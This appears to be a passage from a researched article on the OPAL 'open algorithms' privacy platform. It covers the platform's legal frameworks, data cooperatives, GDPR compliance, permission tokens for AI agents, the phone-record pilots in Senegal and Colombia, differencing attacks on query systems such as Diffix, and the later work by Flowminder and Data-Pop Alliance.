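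In the submission, the team asked the US government to pay for a "living lab" where people would use the system in everyday life. It would start with 10,000 people and grow to more than 100,000, then to more than a million. The team suggested beginning in a neighbourhood or small community and expanding to a mid-sized city, with Boulder, Austin, Rochester, Hartford and Boston as possible sites. The lab could also start with a group such as veterans. A year later, Hardjono and Pentland mentioned only small test deployments in narrow fields.

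### The contracts behind the code

Law must cover much of what the software cannot guarantee. Hardjono and Pentland borrowed their legal model from digital identity systems. In the United States, these systems rest on three layers of law. The bottom layer is general commercial law, which applies to them as it does to other businesses. The middle layer consists of laws written for identity systems in general, such as Virginia's Electronic Identity Management Act. The top layer is the trust framework, a set of rules for one system, which private members usually adopt by contract.

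An OPAL network would need its own trust framework. In the loan example, the rules would have to ensure that the bank matched the applicant to the right records, gave the lender a correct result and protected the applicant's data while it held them. They would also have to determine who pays if she loses the loan because the bank confused her with someone else. The members, including the people the data describes, would decide how much private information an answer may reveal.

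That last decision determines how much privacy OPAL provides, and the 2017 paper does not suggest a limit. It leaves the technical operating rules and the contracts to future work, so two networks could follow every OPAL principle and still offer very different protection.

### Data cooperatives

In 2019, Hardjono and Pentland proposed the data cooperative, an organisation that could represent people in such a network. Members would pool their personal data and elect the cooperative's leaders. The cooperative would owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first. This was a shift from the New Deal on Data, which had relied mainly on individual ownership rights.

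Members would keep their data in personal stores, at the cooperative or elsewhere, and the cooperative would use OPAL to analyse the data. Drivers for Uber and Lyft, for instance, could find out whether they earned as much as others on similar routes. The cooperative would use the results to help members and negotiate better prices, rather than to make money from their data. Hardjono and Pentland thought American credit unions could take on this role quickly, since they had almost 100 million members and mostly managed accounts through regional associations with common software.

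In the car-loan example, the applicant would ask her cooperative to run the algorithms and send the lender a signed statement. The statement would be valid for a short time and only for that loan, and its terms would restrict passing it on. This reduces the conflict of interest in vetting, because the organisation that approves the code has a duty to the person whose data is used. But the lender would have to trust an organisation that works for the applicant and may use private algorithms the lender cannot inspect.

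The cooperative also needs its own copies of data that companies already hold, so it creates another target for thieves. If it outsources its computing, as many small credit unions do, its contracts must forbid the contractor and any subcontractors from looking at the data. Even a loyal cooperative could be intrusive. Hardjono and Pentland imagined one that used location data to find members who neglected their health, and then intervened or negotiated discounts on health services. Not all members would welcome this, so the bylaws would need to set limits.

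The idea still has supporters. A review with the same main title, *Data Cooperatives* (2025), also treats the duty to members as one of the model's most significant features. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (2025), from Project Liberty Institute and Decentralization Research Center, draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 38 leaders and experts, but its stated purpose is still to lay the groundwork for an alternative that could scale.

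### Does OPAL satisfy the GDPR?

The 2019 paper claims, too strongly, that OPAL "substantially addresses the various issues raised by the GDPR" because data never leave their repository. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, regulates the processing of personal data. Article 4 defines processing to include storing, consulting and using data, so a bank that runs an algorithm on its own computers is processing personal data even if the data stay there.

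OPAL does help with parts of the GDPR that Hardjono and Pentland quote. Article 5 requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and with OPAL a lender can receive one number instead of five years of statements. Article 7 requires an organisation relying on consent to be able to prove it, which signed tokens would make easier. OPAL is stricter than the GDPR in asking for consent every time, since the GDPR also allows processing on other grounds, such as a legal obligation.

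But even if the data never leave the bank, it may have no right to hold them, may keep them too long, or may have recorded them inaccurately. The answer about the applicant is itself personal data, so the lender takes on legal duties when it receives it. If software alone then rejects her application, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions (Article 22) may also apply. OPAL could make it easier to comply with the GDPR, but using it does not guarantee compliance.

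### Permissions for AI agents

Hardjono and Pentland have since reused part of the consent system for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person. They co-wrote *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which proposes giving each agent a signed token that identifies its user and lists what it may do. A website could check the token before letting the agent make a purchase. The token could also carry an expiry date and point to a log of the agent's actions.

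For people with several agents, the paper suggests User-Managed Access, the protocol Hardjono and Pentland had chosen for OPAL. Users could set rules in one place for all their agents. They could write these rules in ordinary language, which a language model would translate into precise permissions for the users to check. South and colleagues did not consider ordinary language reliable enough to enforce permissions by itself. They also warned that people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them.

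This carries over OPAL's permissions and logging, but not its central restriction, which is that a querier receives only the result of an approved calculation. An agent with permission to open a folder can read the files in it.

In a talk on "loyal agents", Pentland returned to the idea of using data without sharing them, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025). Such an agent could run on its owner's phone or laptop and would have a legal duty to act in the owner's interest, as a doctor does for a patient. He thought existing law was sufficient for this. Pentland was developing the software with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and expected its subscribers to start trying it in early 2026. The article does not mention OPAL, but the proposed duty is close to the one he wanted for data cooperatives. Even a loyal agent will have to reveal some information,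 such as where and when its owner wants to travel when it books a flight.

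## OPAL on phone records in Senegal and Colombia

OPAL's main practical trial was a pair of pilots on call detail records, one with the phone company Sonatel, Orange's subsidiary in Senegal, and one with Telefónica Colombia. The partners wanted to turn these billing logs into statistics that governments and charities could use, such as the number of people in each district at a given hour, while keeping the logs on the companies' servers.

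Orange had already let researchers work on phone data in two competitions, in 2012 and 2014. But in *OPAL*, a November 2017 article for an Orange newsletter, de Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda complained that getting access to such data was still slow and complicated, and that companies granted it only for limited periods. According to The Innovator's *A New Take On Privacy By Design*, researchers during the 2014 Ebola outbreak could not get phone records that might have helped curb the epidemic, even though phone operators and UN agencies had pushed for their release.

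In *OPAL's vision to leverage data for societal development*, Pentland and Letouzé (2017) hoped that better local statistics would help Senegal with its floods and Colombia with landslides, violence and inequality. Emmanuel Letouzé, who directed the pilots, told The Innovator that a census takes place only every ten years, so rescuers don't know where people were just before a disaster. Distress messages on social media can mislead rescuers, because anyone who can post still has a phone signal and is probably better off than the people nobody hears from. Phone counts also miss some people, including those without phones, customers of other operators, and anyone whose nearest antenna is under water.

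### Who paid and who built it

The founding partners were Orange, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, a group led by Letouzé that works on data and development. Telefónica, the national statistics offices of both countries and Colombia's planning department joined them for the pilots.

OPAL's first substantial funding was a $250,000 grant from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and a World Bank fund. The grant paid for a study of what users needed, a first white paper written with MIT, and a coordinator, according to the Partnership's *OPAL Case Study*. The French development agency, AFD, then provided €1.5 million for the two pilots.

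Imperial, the MIT Media Lab, Orange and Telefónica shared the technical work, while Data-Pop Alliance and the World Economic Forum led on governance and training. Pentland sat on the executive committee, but the project's status slides, OPAL (2018), list its three full-time developers at Imperial, where his former student de Montjoye now worked. The main technical paper, *OPAL*, also came from Imperial, not Pentland's laboratory. Oehmichen, Jain and two colleagues (2019) presented it at a big data conference in Los Angeles, and Jain has since written that the four of them built the system at Imperial.

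### From call records to a head count

Suppose Senegal's statistics office wants to know how many people were in each district of Dakar between eight and nine on a certain evening. On the full platform, the request would go roughly like this:

1. Sonatel keeps the call records on a server on its own premises, with a pseudonym in place of each customer's name and number.
2. An authorised user at the statistics office chooses the population-density algorithm and sets the date, hour and areas. The platform checks who is asking and keeps a record of the request.
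3. If the platform has already calculated the answer, it can reuse it. Otherwise a scheduler divides the work among several machines.
4. The platform gives each customer a new temporary pseudonym and runs the algorithm on that customer's records alone, inside a sandbox. For someone who made two calls through antennas in Pikine and one in Rufisque, the algorithm might return "Pikine".
5. The platform adds up the customers in each district and checks that the totals protect their privacy.
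6. It signs the table of totals and sends it to the statistics office.

The software has a separate component for most of these jobs. The installation notes, OPAL (2020), list seven: an interface, a cache of earlier answers, a service that manages the algorithms, a scheduler, a computing service, a database and a privacy service. According to OPAL's guide for programmers, a developer adds an algorithm by writing a function that takes one customer's records and the request's settings. The function can use bandicoot, an open-source toolbox for phone metadata that de Montjoye wrote with Luc Rocher and Pentland.

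Running the algorithm on one customer at a time prevents a dishonest one from combining many people's records in its output, and the changing pseudonyms make it harder to follow someone from one run to the next. The algorithm could still return a secret code in place of a district, but a code that applied to only one customer would produce a total of one, which a check for small groups should catch.

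The same rule makes some useful questions hard to answer. De Cordes and colleagues wanted epidemiologists to be able to calculate rates of contact between people, which is difficult with code that processes one person's records at a time. Population density is much easier to calculate. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) recommends aggregate data for mapping populations because this requires only the number of users at each place and time.

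Before the pilots ran, De Cordes and colleagues designed the platform with a target of handling several years of records from 10 million customers. Oehmichen and colleagues later evaluated how well it scaled and how easily it could be extended. The pilots had two years of call records available in Senegal and three in Colombia.

### Deciding which questions to allow

Before the software was finished, the partners asked potential users what they wanted from it. The team interviewed government bodies, companies, universities and research groups, then held a workshop in each country, with 48 participants in Dakar and 35 in Bogotá. Ricard, in *Open Algorithms*, counted 46 possible uses and indicators in Senegal and 40 in Colombia. Most of the Senegalese ideas concerned health, employment and the economy, education, or farming and food. In Colombia, the most prominent areas were transport, demographics,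 agriculture, and peace after the civil conflict.

These were ideas for what OPAL might do, and the pilots supported only a few of them. The demonstration versions had three algorithms. Participants doubted that technology was the main obstacle. They worried about regulation, a lack of trained staff, organisations that were not used to sharing data, and political interference in the project.

Each new algorithm was to pass three checks. Scientists would review the method, engineers would test the code and its privacy protection, and a local body would judge the intended use. De Cordes and colleagues wanted the last check because a statistic can cause harm without identifying anyone. For example, a count showing that 300 people have just moved into a Colombian valley would help an armed group that is looking for them.

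The partners called the local body a CODE, from the French and Spanish for a council on development and ethics. According to OPAL's slides, each council would have ten to twelve member organisations, each with one unpaid representative. Members would serve for a year and meet every three months. They would advise on bias, legal compliance and sensitive uses, and hear complaints from communities. De Cordes and colleagues also wanted lawyers, civil society and the phone company to take part, and invited the country's privacy authority to join.

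The extent of the councils' power is less clear. Pentland and Letouzé described an advisory committee that would provide "guidance and oversight", but De Cordes and colleagues wrote that the platform could run only algorithms that the governance body had validated. An advisory council could object to a government using phone records against a minority, but would need a veto to prevent it.

The Colombian council's independence was another difficulty. Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian peace research group, represented civil society on the council and was also one of the platform's first testers. It planned to estimate displacement caused by the conflict, study where small-scale drug dealing had moved after a police operation, and identify prisons linked to extortion by phone. These are serious problems, but the last two projects come close to police work. A council should be free to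 refuse such projects, which is harder when the applicant is a member. Workshop participants had suggested a separate body to choose the council's members, and expert committees for each subject.

### How two safe counts can expose one person

Keeping the raw data in place protects them from being copied, but an analyst can still subtract one answer from another, as CouponInc could with openPDS's group counts. Suppose an approved algorithm counts the customers near a clinic on a given afternoon. It allows users to leave out the residents of any village they choose, and refuses to return a count below 20. An analyst runs it twice:

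- Everyone near the clinic: 25
- Everyone near the clinic except residents of one village: 24

If the analyst knows that the only Sonatel customer in that village is a teacher, the analyst can infer that the teacher was near the clinic. The analyst can learn this even though both counts were above the minimum, the code did what its reviewers had approved, and the records never left Sonatel's server.

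Random noise makes this harder. If the platform adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to each count, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the analyst learns little from one subtraction. But if the analyst can repeat the pair of queries 100 times with fresh noise and average the differences, the standard deviation falls to about 0.28, which is small enough to detect a difference of one person.

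Diffix, a commercial query system from the company Aircloak, defended against such repetition. Analysts could ask an unlimited number of questions, but Diffix produced its noise by a fixed rule, from the wording of the question and the identities of the people who matched, so asking the same question again gave the same noise. Diffix also suppressed counts below a threshold of about four. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2019) found that this noise could reveal private information. Two of them, Andrea Gadotti and de Montjoye, also worked on OPAL, and AFD supported the research.

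Their attack also subtracts one count from another. Suppose the attacker knows enough facts about Bob to single him out and wants to learn whether he has a certain disease. The attacker sends two queries that count people without the disease, worded so that Bob is the only person who could be in one group and not the other. If Bob has the disease, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts the counts. If he doesn't have it, the groups differ by one person and much less of the noise cancels. With five known facts, the variance of the difference is 2 if Bob has the disease and 12 if he doesn't.

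One pair of queries is not conclusive, so the stronger version of the attack repeats the pair with small changes in wording that leave the groups the same. For example, a query for people aged 37 can add the condition that their age is not 62. Diffix treats this as a new query and adds new noise. Across these repetitions, the difference between the two counts stays almost the same if Bob is ill but varies noticeably if he is healthy.

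Gadotti and colleagues reimplemented Diffix's counting method from its published description and attacked 1,000 people in each of four data sets. One held two million synthetic phone records, modelled on real human behaviour and the locations of British antennas. In the phone records, the attacker knew six times and places at which the target had used a phone, and had to work out whether the target had also been at another place at a certain time. The attack was right for 91.3 percent of targets, compared with half for guessing. On the other three data sets, which covered income and credit, it was right for 87 to 97 percent of the people tested.

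The attack needed a median of 304 queries per person. A version designed to use fewer queries never needed more than 32, and reached 91.7 percent accuracy on the 55.4 percent of people it targeted. A limit on the number of queries would therefore have to be very strict to work by itself.

These success rates are for attacks on Diffix, and OPAL would be harder to attack in this way. Its users cannot write their own queries, so they cannot add a pointless condition about age unless an approved algorithm has a setting for it. They also have to identify themselves, and the platform records what they ask. But an algorithm with flexible settings for time and place could still allow subtraction, as in the clinic example, and two users could split the questions between them. Reviewers therefore have to consider both an algorithm's code and the combinations of settings it permits.

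Ordinary published totals can also reveal whether someone is in the data when many of them are combined. Suppose each hourly count has a random error with a standard deviation of 3, and one man appears in 100 of the counts over a month. An attacker who knew what the counts would have been without him could subtract those from the published counts and add up the differences. The sum would be about 100 if he was in the data and about 0 if he was not, with a typical error of 30. In practice the attacker would have to estimate the counts without him, which is difficult because crowds vary by far more than one person from day to day.

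Knowing the man's routine would be the easier part. De Montjoye's group at Imperial, now called the AI Security and Privacy Lab, reports that he and Arnaud Tournier built profiles of people's movements that correctly identified them 79 percent of the time in a location data set of half a million people. The profiles lost only about 1 percent of their accuracy per week. The experiment used individual traces, so it does not measure how much OPAL's totals reveal, but it does show how much an outsider could know about a person before querying OPAL.

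OPAL's developers became more careful about what they promised. In 2017, de Cordes and colleagues wrote that the technical mechanisms "ensure that information about individual persons cannot be extracted". In *Beyond de-identification*, Gadotti (2022) presented OPAL as a layered system that reduces the risk of attacks in practice. In this view, approved code, access limits, checks on the totals and a record of every query each stop some attacks, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

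This is a reasonable response to the Diffix study, which had recommended the same approach. Differential privacy would give a stronger guarantee, but Gadotti and colleagues argued that it often requires so much noise, or so few queries, that organisations avoid it. But like SafeAnswers, these layers don't limit what a series of answers can reveal, so Sonatel would have to rely on people trying to break the system and reporting what they found.

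### What the pilots delivered

The first version was much simpler than the design. In May 2018 it ran on a separate server at Sonatel and only displayed results calculated in advance from 2013 call records. Users could look at population density, call volumes and migration, but could not run new calculations on the data. OPAL described it in its slides as a temporary solution that would let outsiders start testing.

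By about the end of that year, both countries had servers, the data protection authorities had given approval, and the partners had set up the local councils. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reported that the full platform was working from start to finish on real data from Senegal and undergoing security tests. For Colombia, it reported a demonstration version, a server and three years of available records, but no full run on real data.

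The first testers in Senegal included the national statistics office, AFD, the Polytechnic University of Milan and IPAR, a Senegalese research organisation. IPAR planned to map weekly markets and study how people travelled to them. Agreeing a contract with Sonatel had taken time because neither side had done anything like it before.

Gadotti and Jain later wrote that the platform was deployed in Senegal and Colombia, so Colombia probably caught up with Senegal. But deployment does not show that a ministry or rescue service acted on an OPAL statistic, and the Global Partnership described the testers' projects as plans. De Montjoye told The Innovator that in 2019 and 2020 the team would focus on developing the platform further and applying the data to problems such as poverty and education. The partners needed at least $2 million more for this and hoped to work in up to ten countries by 2025.

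The platform's public code dates from February 2020. The repository with the installation files was last updated in May 2026, but its description still reads "Code as of 20-02-2020".

### Flowminder and Data-Pop Alliance

In early 2020, OPAL's founders asked Flowminder, a non-profit that had used phone data after earthquakes in Haiti and Nepal, to take over the work with phone companies. Flowminder kept the general idea but replaced the software with its own open-source program, FlowKit, which runs behind the phone company's firewall and produces anonymous totals. AFD and the Hewlett Foundation paid for the new programme, which began with the operator Digicel Haiti. OPAL's founders became advisers to the programme.

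Flowminder planned an online platform where approved users could see some older data for free and pay for recent estimates, to make the service less dependent on donors. In Haiti, the free data would cover three months of movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. A national committee, much like OPAL's councils, would monitor the work.

The evidence for FlowKit is stronger. When it announced the funding, Flowminder reported that FlowKit was already in use at Digicel Haiti, at phone companies in Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Namibia, and at Mozambique's telecoms regulator. This shows that phone companies will run outside software on their own records and release only totals, but it is not evidence about Imperial's platform, which is a different program.

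Data-Pop Alliance kept the OPAL name and has used it more and more broadly. At a migration conference in Turkey, it taught a workshop with a mock-up of the platform, according to its *DPA Presents Hands-On OPAL Workshop at HumMingBird Conference in Turkey*. Participants sent queries and got immediate results, but these had been calculated beforehand from synthetic phone data.

More recently, Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* describes OPAL as a system for coordinating development and humanitarian work. Its pilot in Senegal, OPAL for Flood, combines satellite images, other data and reports from communities to predict where floods will strike. It is then supposed to warn residents and help officials decide where to put pumps or send money. The page still mentions sending code to the data, but its description of the flood pilot does not mention phone records.

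Data-Pop Alliance also lists finished projects where it says OPAL and its technology have "proven effective". One project ran in Morocco from August 2022 to October 2023 and used Google searches to track mental health, satellite data to measure water stress, and a Facebook survey to assess computer skills. None of these methods requires a company to run approved code on its customers' private records. They may be good ways to improve official statistics, but the project provides little evidence about whether the original OPAL design works.
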